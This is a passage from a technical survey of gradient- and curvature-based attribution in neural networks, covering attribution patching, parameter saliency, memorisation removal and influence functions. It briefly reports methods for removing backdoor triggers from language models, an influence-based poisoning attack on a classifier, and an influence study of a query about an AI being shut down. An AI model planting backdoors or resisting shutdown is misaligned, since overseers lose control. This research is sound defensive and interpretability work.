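In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in true patching effects and were typically about twice the true size. The estimates still recovered known circuits better than an established method based on repeated patching. In models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that ranking components by gradient and then patching the top ones identified most of the important components with far less computation than the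 alternatives. The method missed a small minority, mainly because attention was saturated or because a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The figures below are the average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

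| Task | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the right name | 22.3% | 19.8% |
| Giving a larger number | 35.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a fact | 68.7% | 53.2% |

The larger model did better on all three tasks, but the task mattered more than model size. Within the Gemma family, however, the error on facts was higher at 9 billion parameters (60.8%) than at 2 billion (51.7%). Rank correlations between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect but only 27th by gradient. Even so, 95% of the top 20 heads by true effect were also in the top 20 by gradient.

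Adding a curvature term, as in the second-order estimate for removing a weight, cut Llama's error on names to 8.4%. Splitting the change into five steps cut it to 3.5%. On facts, the same two corrections reduced the error only to 50.5% and 48.7%.

Gradients can also fail almost completely to predict patching effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots (rank correlation 0.10).

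Patching one component at a time misses some backups, so even a perfect estimate of each patch's effect would not reveal them all. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others. These interactions hide some components in GPT-2's names circuit and exaggerate the effects of others.

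Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a case very close to min(1, a + b) inside attention itself. Write r_j for a head's relevance score for position j, and s_j for the resulting weight in the head's average (the weights add up to 1). If g_j is the output's sensitivity to s_j, the gradient for a score is

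∂f/∂r_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k · (g_j − g_k)

Suppose three positions have values 1, 1 and 0 and weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output is 1. Blocking either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Blocking both changes the output to 0. The formula gives a gradient of zero for both scores, because raising the weight on one position lowers the weight on the other, which has the same value.

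If every score has a gradient of zero, so do the weights that produce the scores. But setting those weights to zero would make all three scores equal, and the output would fall to 2/3.

Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they checked, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They compare these cases to a firing squad of two soldiers where either shot would kill the prisoner. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes both look innocent. To correct for this, they compute gradients as if attention were spread more evenly, which better approximates the effect of blocking several positions at once. Combined with two other corrections, this gave the best average result on a benchmark for finding circuits.

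But Zhang and Wang found that the corrected gradients predicted the effect of patching single components less well than ordinary gradients did on 12 of 13 tasks. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the change being considered, because the joint effect is relevant only if that change would alter several of the interacting scores.

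## Importance to one prediction and importance to all of them

A component can matter to a query because it matters to every query. Removing Llama-7B's super weight stops the model from completing "Winter is" with "cold", but it also makes its other predictions worse. To explain or change that answer, one needs parameters whose effect on this query is large compared with their effect on other queries.

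A raw gradient doesn't distinguish parameters that matter to one prediction from those that matter to all of them, because parameters that most outputs share tend to have large gradients on most inputs. Some researchers correct for this by comparing each parameter's gradient with that gradient's usual size. Others differentiate a contrastive objective, which rewards a change in the prediction being studied and penalises changes in other outputs.

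### Comparing a gradient with its usual size

Parameter saliency, the method for tracing an image classifier's mistakes, uses the first correction. Levin and colleagues tested it mainly on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They start from the size of each weight's loss gradient on one image and average it over the n_k weights of each filter k:

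s_k = (1/n_k) Σ_(i in k) |∂L/∂θ_i|

On average, filters in the early layers had the highest scores. Early filters detect edges and textures, which occur in almost every photograph, and their effects build up through the later layers. To find filters that are unusually sensitive on one image, Levin and colleagues convert each score to a z-score:

z_k = (s_k − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of filter k's score over the validation images. Suppose an early filter has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 4 and a score of 14 on the image, which gives a z-score of 1. A late filter with a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a score of 0.8 has a z-score of 6, so it ranks first, although its gradient is much smaller. A small step of the same size in the early filter's weights could still change the loss more. The z-score measures how unusual a gradient is,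 not how much the parameter affects the output.

Standardising does help with the rescaling problem described earlier. Rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies a weight's gradient by the same factor on every image, so the factor cancels when we divide by that weight's own standard deviation. (For a whole filter the cancellation can be inexact, since rescaling an earlier neuron affects only some of the filter's weights.)

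Levin and colleagues found that misclassified images have higher z-scores than correctly classified ones, and they take this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning. But the loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p_c, so misclassified images would tend to score higher even if no particular filter were malfunctioning.

The interventions are better evidence. When Levin and colleagues switched off the 100 most salient filters for each misclassified ImageNet photograph, the network's confidence in the wrong class fell by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Confidence in the right class peaked after about 20 filters were switched off. The share of corrected images peaked at 12% after about 30 and then declined, presumably because some of the salient filters were also needed to recognise the object. Since all these images started out misclassified, any disturbance can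 correct a few of them, and switching off random filters also corrected some, but more slowly.

They also adjusted the filters instead of removing them, by taking one step of gradient descent on a single misclassified image. Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as adjusting the whole network. It also corrected more of the image's "neighbours" than adjusting random filters or the least salient ones. Neighbours are other misclassified images, from a separate test set, with similar saliency profiles. Many neighbours share a recognisable cause of error. For example, the network confused beagles with basset hounds in photographs that hid the dogs' legs, whose length is a major difference between the breeds.

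Some of this transfer is expected, because Levin and colleagues selected neighbours for having large gradients in the same filters. It isn't guaranteed, because the profile ignores the sign of the gradient. A beagle mistaken for a basset hound can be a neighbour of a basset hound mistaken for a beagle, and a step that corrects one of these errors could make the other worse.

### The criticism from extreme value theory

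Wang and Sato point out that ranking filters by z-score ranks them by how rare their scores are only if every filter's scores follow a normal distribution. Gradient sizes often don't. A z-score above 3 occurs about 0.13% of the time in a filter with normally distributed scores, but 1.8% of the time, about 14 times as often, in one whose scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail.

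Their alternative comes from extreme value theory, which statisticians use to estimate the risk of rare floods and financial losses. For each filter, they fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest tenth of its scores. They then estimate the probability of a score as high as the one on the misclassified image, and rank the filters with the lowest probabilities first. This method does not assume that the scores are normally distributed.

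The two rankings favour different layers. In ResNet-50, 73.6% of the top 25 filters by z-score came from the last of five groups of layers, compared with 50.8% of the top 25 by the new method. That group contains about 41% of the filters by Wang and Sato's count. They suspect that dividing by σ_k causes the difference, because gradients in early layers are larger and also vary more.

On ImageNet, the difference hardly mattered. Both methods corrected about half of the misclassified images by changing 25 filters in one step. The cruder rule of choosing the filters with the largest gradients in the last group did better than either by 5 to 10 percentage points, so favoring late layers did no harm there and may have helped.

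Wang and Sato then trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on handwritten digits against a black background and tested it on colour photographs of house numbers. They expected errors to come from filters throughout the network, since it had never needed to extract features from such photographs. Ranking by z-score still put 96% of the top 20 filters in the last group, compared with 40% for the new method. Adjusting only the last group now changed almost nothing. Adjusting the filters chosen by the new method reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 6%, compared with 2% for those chosen by z-score. These improvements are small but support the claim that z-scores can miss faulty early filters.

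### Changing one output and holding the others fixed

Standardising compares gradients across images but doesn't measure how a change would affect the other images. A contrastive objective includes that effect. Maini and colleagues' search for neurons was an early example, and Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues adapted the idea to text in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024).

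They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters, and 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from its training data. The model had memorised 442 of them: given the first 50 tokens, it produced the next 50 exactly. To make it forget one of these paragraphs, they minimise

−L(memorised paragraph) + KL(other paragraphs)

The first term pushes up the loss on the memorised paragraph. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on a batch of non-memorised paragraphs have moved from their original values.

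Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of this objective, selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest entries, and froze the rest. They then took ten steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. For comparison, they did the same with all the weights and with a random 0.1%. (They left out biases and the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors.)

This is one of the clearest successes for choosing weights by gradient size. Training only the high-gradient weights removed more of the memorised text than training all of them, and it changed the model's continuations of other paragraphs less. Training the random weights didn't achieve the goal at all. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to replace each memorised continuation with a plausible alternative. Training only the high-gradient weights worked as well as training all of them, although replacing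 text was harder than removing it. In both experiments, it was difficult to keep the continuations of other paragraphs entirely unchanged.

### What the contrast contributes

The choice of weights was less contrastive than it looks. Before the first step, the model is identical to the original, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. If researchers select the weights at that point, as the paper describes, the divergence term does not affect the selection. They choose the weights with the largest loss gradients on the memorised paragraph, including any that matter for every other paragraph. The divergence term has an effect only in later steps, when it limits how far those weights move.

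The model with weights A to D from the first section shows why this can matter. Suppose we want to lower the query's sum, 5.7, while preserving the answer to one other prompt, which has a value of 4 for C's feature and lacks D's. We minimise the query's sum plus half the squared change in the other prompt's sum, moving only C and D. If c is the change in C, the gradients are

for C: 4 + 16c    for D: 1

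C ranks first at the start, when c = 0. If we therefore freeze D, C falls by 0.25 and stops, because its gradient is then zero. The query's sum has dropped only to 4.7, so the model still answers "Seattle". If we leave D free, it can keep falling until the answer changes, without affecting the other prompt. To choose D in advance, we would need to know the penalty's curvature, which determines how fast the penalty grows as each weight moves.

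### Why the test is partly circular

Adam also gives the high-gradient weights an advantage over the random ones. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. On the first step these averages amount to g_i and g_i², so the step is

−η · g_i / √(g_i²) = −η · (sign of g_i)

Every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly the same distance η, however large or small its gradient is. To first order, the objective therefore changes by

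−η · Σ |g_i|

where the sum runs over the trainable weights. Among all sets of a given size, the set with the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible by definition. The steps stay similar in size for a while afterwards, as long as the gradients don't change much.

For example, suppose that in every thousand weights, one has a gradient of 1 and the others have gradients of 0.01. Per thousand weights in the model, the first step lowers the objective by 1η if we train the top 0.1%, and by about 0.011η on average, or about 91 times less, if we train a random 0.1%. We can infer from the random set's failure after ten steps that gradients vary a lot in size, but not where the paragraph is stored.

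The comparison with training all the weights isn't circular in this way. In the example, training all of them lowers the objective by 11η, so it should easily do better. In Stoehr and colleagues' experiment it did slightly worse, which is evidence that a small set of weights is enough. The lower damage to other paragraphs is harder to interpret. If a thousand times as many weights each move the same distance, the model moves about 32 times as far in total (the square root of 1,000), so training everything may do more damage because it changes the model more. A better control would increase the step size for the random weights until training them removed as much memorised text as training the selected weights, and then compare the damage.

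Even a perfect result would show only where gradient descent can act. Training could suppress a memorised answer by changing a weight like c in the last section, which has a large gradient but contributes nothing to the answer. Suppressed text may also be recoverable. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models still reproduced an average of 23 tokens of a memorised passage after sparse fine-tuning, and 36 when testers varied where the prompt began.

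### Do memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers?

Stoehr and colleagues also compared the gradients of 50 memorised and 50 non-memorised paragraphs, layer by layer, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. According to the caption of the main chart, memorised paragraphs have lower absolute gradients in the lower layers. According to the abstract, main text and conclusion, their gradients there are larger than those of other paragraphs.

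A caption in the appendix suggests how both could be partly right. It describes memorised paragraphs as having smaller gradients overall but larger ones in the lower layers. We would expect the smaller total because the model makes only small errors when predicting these paragraphs. The safest conclusion is that the lower layers account for a larger share of the gradient in memorised paragraphs. It is uncertain whether the gradients there are also larger in absolute terms.

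The most prominent component was an attention head in layer 1, which attends mainly to the rarest words in the prompt. However, activation patching identified other components. Dentan and colleagues link the lower layers to text that the model can largely guess, and they doubt that these layers play the same role in all memorised text. Several of Stoehr and colleagues' example paragraphs are predictable kinds of text, such as web-page code and newsletter sign-up notices.

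### Tests with a known answer

Whether a method finds where text is stored is easier to test when the location is already known, so Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) chose the location themselves in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in the MLP blocks and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons.

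All five did much better than chance. Hard Concrete did best. It learns a mask over all the neurons at once, switching off as many as possible while keeping the memorised sentence intact. When the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method could select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the right ones in three of the four models. Slimming, which also learns a mask, came second. Integrated gradients, which averages a neuron's gradient as its activity rises from zero to its actual value, did less well, performing about the same as removing each neuron separately.

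In a second benchmark, Chang and colleagues looked for passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows where these are stored, so the researchers switched off the chosen neurons and counted how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted. They also measured the damage to other memorised passages. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL with 0.5% of neurons switched off, in percentage points of accuracy.

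| How the neurons were chosen | Loss on the target passage | Loss on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Slimming (learned mask) | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Removing each neuron separately | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Size of activity | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learned masks removed the most, and integrated gradients did the least damage to other passages apart from random choice. But a method that removes less of everything will also do less damage. With only 0.1% of the neurons, Hard Concrete removed 34.6 points of the target and 2.4 points on other passages, which is slightly more specific than the integrated gradients result in the table. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, integrated gradients was more specific, removing 2.1 points elsewhere compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete when each removed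 about 30 points of the target.

Removing neurons one at a time didn't find the best group. Chang and colleagues attribute the masks' success to choosing neurons together, which fits the evidence that components can compensate for each other. The masks also depend on gradients, since gradient descent trains them, but it uses a long series of gradients, each computed with many neurons partly switched off, rather than a single gradient computed on the intact model.

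None of the methods found a set of neurons that affected only one passage. Switching off the neurons chosen for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Adding a penalty for harm to other text

Hard Concrete's objective includes only the target passage, so it doesn't penalise selecting neurons that are important to other text. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, measured the effect of adding such a penalty. They compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation, most of which remove neurons or weights after training. Durable adds up the gradients over memorised passages and zeroes the weights with the largest totals in each layer. Subnet learns a mask that identifies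 weights important to the memorised passages. BalancedSubnet also learns a mask, but with a penalty for selecting weights that are important to other text.

| | Pythia-2.8B: passages still recited | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: passages still recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Durable | 6.9% | 35.5 | 6.1% | 33.1 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
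| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

Durable zeroes the weights with the largest gradients instead of training them, so the argument about Adam's steps doesn't apply to it. Those weights were clearly important to the memorised passages, but they were also important to ordinary text. In the larger model, zeroing them raised the average loss on ordinary text by 0.53, compared with 0.16 for BalancedSubnet, which removed about as much memorised text. Durable was faster, taking 10 seconds compared with almost four minutes for BalancedSubnet.

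The difference between Subnet and BalancedSubnet is the best available measure of the penalty's effect. In the smaller model, perplexity rose by 1.0 point with the penalty and 8.1 without it, and recitation was slightly lower with the penalty. In the larger model, perplexity rose by 3.3 points instead of 9.9, but recitation was about three points higher with the penalty.

Gradient size did much worse at removing backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make a model produce a fixed output. In a small four-layer language model, Durable left 93.5% of the backdoors working and raised perplexity from 63 to 190. BalancedSubnet removed all of them and raised perplexity to 72. Several other methods, including Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, removed none.

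### Separating shared from specialised weights by curvature

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the text to be removed. Merullo and colleagues tried to avoid needing them by keeping the directions in weight space that many inputs share and deleting the rest. As described earlier, shared directions have higher curvature on average, so they ranked the directions in the MLP blocks of three OLMo-2 7B layers by estimated curvature. They kept the top directions that together made up 60% of the total and removed the others.

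The table shows how much memorised text the model still recited exactly. Merullo and colleagues trained BalancedSubnet on passages from the same collection as those in the first column, but none of the methods used the historical quotations.

| | Memorised training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
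| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

A method trained on particular examples mostly removed text like those examples, while the curvature edit also worked on a different kind of text. The curvature edit still relied partly on examples, because the researchers used memorised text to choose which layers to edit. The last row complicates the explanation, because deleting the directions with the smallest singular values worked about as well. This method uses only the weights, with no gradients or curvature estimates.

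The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in other tests. A version of OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters still reproduced 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value edit. Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. Both edits reduced the share of mislabelled images that received their memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave 66.5% of these images their true labels, compared with 58.9% after the other edit and 10.5% before. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

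The edit can't separate unwanted memorisation from other specialised knowledge. The language model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in a supplied text. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one problem, it correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Like a memorised passage, a rarely used fact depends on weights that few other outputs rely on.

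Average curvature therefore helps to separate shared weights from specialised ones, but it doesn't show which prediction a specialised weight serves. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the curvature of an image generator's loss with respect to the input image instead of the weights, and this measure has a similar limit. Curvature on training images separates from curvature on new images at the point in training when the model shifts to memorising, but the curvature at a single image doesn't show how many copies of it were in the training data.

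## Influence functions: training gradient, curvature and query together

An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less during training. It combines the example's gradient, the curvature of the training loss and the query's output gradient. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

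### From a training example to a prediction

Let R be the average training loss, and suppose training has reached its minimum. The gradient of R, written ∇R, is zero there. Now give one training example, with loss L_m, a small extra weight ε. The parameters move by some amount Δ to the minimum of R + ε · L_m, where the gradient must again be zero:

∇R(θ + Δ) + ε · ∇L_m(θ + Δ) = 0

∇R starts at zero and changes at the rate given by the Hessian H, so after a small move it is approximately HΔ. The second term already contains the small number ε, so we can use the example's gradient at the old parameters, written g. This gives HΔ + εg = 0, or

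Δ = −ε · H⁻¹g

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. The query's output then changes by its own gradient, q, times this movement, added up over all parameters. Per unit of extra weight, that is

influence = −q · (H⁻¹g)

In a training set of N examples, each has a weight of 1/N. Setting ε to 1/N therefore estimates the effect of adding a second copy of the example, and setting ε to −1/N estimates the effect of removing the example. Neither estimate requires retraining.

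In the earlier example with 20 copies of one input (19 "yes" and one "no"), the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 at the minimum. Each "yes" then has a gradient of −0.15 for w2, and the "no" has a gradient of 2.85. The curvature is 0.95 × 0.05 × 3², or 0.4275, and the logit's derivative with respect to w2 is 3. The influence of the "no" on the logit is therefore −3 × 2.85/0.4275 = −20, or −1 after multiplying by 1/20.

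| Change to the training data | Predicted change in the logit | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Add a "yes" | +0.053 | +0.051 |
| Remove a "yes" | −0.053 | −0.054 |
| Remove ten "yes" copies | −0.53 | −0.75 |
| Add a "no" | −1.00 | −0.69 |
| Remove the "no" | +1.00 | no limit |

The estimates are accurate for removing a single ordinary example, less accurate for removing a group of ten, and can fail completely for removing the "no" example. Removing it leaves only "yes" answers, so the loss keeps falling as w2 grows, and the logit rises for as long as training continues.

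### What each parameter contributes

If the Hessian is diagonal, meaning that each parameter's gradient depends only on that parameter, the influence is a simple sum:

influence = −Σ_i q_i · g_i / h_ii

A parameter contributes much to a training example's influence on a query only if the example has a sizeable gradient for it, the query depends on it, and its curvature is low enough for it to move.

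| | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | 10 | 1 |
| Curvature | 100 | 1 |
| Query gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Movement per unit of extra weight | −0.1 | −1 |
| Contribution to the influence | −0.1 | −1 |

θ1 has ten times the training gradient of θ2, but it moves a tenth as far and contributes a tenth as much. High curvature means that the loss on the other training examples would rise steeply if θ1 moved. Multiplying the two gradients without dividing by the curvature would give −10 for θ1 and −1 for θ2, which reverses the ranking.

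When the Hessian isn't diagonal, a parameter can move even if its own training gradient is zero. Suppose H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is, up to a constant factor, the Hessian of a linear model trained with squared error on the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the extra example's gradient is (1, 0), the formula gives a change of −2/3 in θ1 and +1/3 in θ2. Lowering θ1 makes the model's output too low on the input (1, 1), and raising θ2 partly corrects this. If the query depends only on θ2, the example's influence on it is 1/3, even though each parameter has either a zero training gradient or a zero query gradient.

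The simple sum can be recovered by using directions in place of single parameters. If v_k are the directions in which the Hessian is diagonal and c_k are their curvatures, then

influence = −Σ_k (q · v_k) · (g · v_k) / c_k

In the last example, the curvature is 3 in the direction where both parameters rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Most of the influence comes from the second direction, because the training inputs constrain it less.

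To test what the curvature adds, Koh and Liang used a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. With the full formula, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

In another test, a model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The researchers removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. Inspecting the model's weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

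Koh and Liang also used influence to design an attack on a classifier of dogs and fish in which only the last layer was trainable. They attacked each test photograph separately, and for 335 of 591 they could flip the classifier's answer by changing a single training image too slightly for anyone to see. The attack moved the training image in directions where the training data varied little. Curvature is low in those directions, so one example can move the weights a long way.

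### Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet this condition. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, for example, leaves every prediction unchanged, so at a minimum the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Engineers also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and some curvatures may be negative at the stopping point.

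Damping deals with small curvatures by adding a positive number λ to every curvature. This corresponds to a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, and it can change which parameters appear important. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the contributions have the following sizes.

| Damping λ | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 |

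With very strong damping, the curvature hardly matters and the formula ranks parameters by the product of their training and query gradients. Damping also makes the scores depend on how the network divides scale between its layers, because it penalises a step of a given size equally in large and small weights.

To avoid negative curvatures, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G. For a model with one logit z, its entry for parameters i and j is the average over the training examples of

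p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂θ_i · ∂z/∂θ_j

The full Hessian also includes the error p − y times the second derivative of the logit, a term that can be negative. G omits this term, which amounts to treating the logit as linear in the parameters. Under G, a parameter has high curvature if it strongly affects the logits of training examples the model is still uncertain about.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 10^18 entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore compute only the product of the inverse and a vector. They usually compute (G + λI)⁻¹q once for the query, where I is the identity matrix, and then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

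Koh and Liang used a method called LiSSA, which starts with the vector v to be multiplied by the inverse and repeatedly applies the update

r ← v + r − α(G + λI)r

where α is a small step size. Multiplying r by α then gives the estimate. Flat directions take longest. With curvatures of 100 and 1, no damping and α = 0.01, the value for the first parameter is right from the start, while the value for the second reaches about 10% of the correct figure after 10 steps and 99% after about 460. Stopping early therefore underestimates the movement of the parameters that are freest to move. According to Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, accurate results often require thousands of steps, each of which costs at least as much as computing a gradient.

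K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature matrix with one that is easier to invert. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. A weight's gradient is its input activity times the error signal at its output, so the entries of this matrix are averages of products of two activities and two error signals. K-FAC assumes that activities and error signals vary independently, which lets it average the activity products and the error-signal products separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, the full matrix would have 10^12 entries, but K-FAC stores two matrices of a million entries each.

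The assumption of independence can be badly wrong. Suppose one weight's input and error signal are each 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the other half. The average square is 2 for both, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2 × 2 = 4. The actual average squared gradient is 8 if the two are non-zero on the same examples and 0 if they are never non-zero together. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each of them, which gives the right answer in both cases. To apply the damped inverse, EK-FAC splits a gradient into these directions and divides each part by its measured curvature plus λ.

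Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, which let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their influence calculations included only the MLP layers. For a query about an AI system being shut down, the most influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a story in which a man tries to persuade a computer called Hal to go ahead with a departure.

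Plausible passages like these don't show that the estimates are accurate. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's in large models because that error depends only on the measured curvatures. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has found the right directions, but EK-FAC can't find them exactly because it ignores interactions between layers. If a weight in one layer would move to compensate for a change in another, as θ2 did above, EK-FAC doesn't account for that movement.

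### The question that the estimate answers

If a network hasn't reached a minimum and the formula includes damping, the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what it does estimate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters that minimise

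(average change in the predictions on the training data) + ε · L_m + (λ/2) · (distance moved)²

The first term replaces the training loss and measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the trained model, whether or not those predictions were correct. The current parameters are therefore the minimum when ε = 0, even if training stopped early. For cross-entropy, this term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the penalty that Stoehr and colleagues used. The damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the exact rate at which the PBRF parameters move as ε increases from zero.

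This solves the previous section's problem of how to tell in advance that D is a better weight to change than C. The gradients on the query were 4 for C and 1 for D. The penalty for changing the other prompt's answer had a curvature of 16 for C and 0 for D. With damping of 0.1, the formula moves C by 4/16.1, or about 0.25, and D by 1/0.1, or 10, in the direction that lowers the query's sum. D moves further because changing it doesn't disturb the other prediction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly describes the curvature correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that broadly disturb the model.

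Early tests had given conflicting results on whether influence functions also predict the effect of retraining. Koh and Liang found close agreement for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network that hadn't converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. But the test on this network covered only the 100 most influential images, and after removing each one, they continued training from the existing weights. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with retraining in deeper networks and called the estimates "fragile".

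Bae and colleagues explained much of the disagreement. They trained five image classifiers on a tenth of the MNIST digits, removed one randomly chosen training image at a time, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the correlation between the estimated change in test loss and each of three versions of the true change.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training from the finished weights | PBRF |
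|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction are common by chance, so the first two columns show little beyond poor agreement. Agreement with the PBRF is much stronger, although LeNet's rank correlation is only 0.52.

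Bae and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three causes. A network can settle at a different minimum when training starts over, damping holds the estimate near the old parameters, and an unfinished network also changes because retraining trains it for longer. In a small language model, the longer training had the largest effect. The errors from treating the response as linear and from approximating the inverse were usually at least ten times smaller than these effects, but they rose sharply when the researchers removed more examples.

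They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without an example. This is good enough for finding mislabelled images, because the PBRF works for that too. It is less helpful for finding out whether a model would have given the same answer if it had never seen a certain document. Grosse and colleagues say that their tests, too, measure agreement with the PBRF rather than how well the PBRF describes training. They expect influence functions to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

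### Large training gradients and relative influence

An example's influence on any prediction is proportional to its gradient g, so examples with large gradients tend to get high scores for every query. Mislabelled and unusual examples tend to have large gradients and can therefore rank highest even when they have little to do with the query. In the example with 20 copies, the single "no" has 19 times the influence of each "yes".

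Relative influence corrects this by dividing the score by the size of the example's gradient, measured in a way that takes curvature into account:

relative influence = −q · (H⁻¹g) / √(g · (H⁻¹g))

The number under the square root is the size of the example's influence on its own loss. If the curvatures are 100 and 1 and the query gradient is (1, 1), a training example with gradient (10, 1) has a raw score of −1.10 and a relative score of −0.78. A training example with gradient (1, 1) has a raw score of −1.01 and a relative score of −1.00. The example with the larger gradient therefore ranks first by raw score, but the one whose gradient matches the query's ranks first by relative score.

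Relative scores are better for finding examples that specifically concern the query, but they don't predict what removing an example would do. In the one-weight model, the "no" and each "yes" have relative scores of equal size and opposite sign, although removing the "no" changes the model far more.

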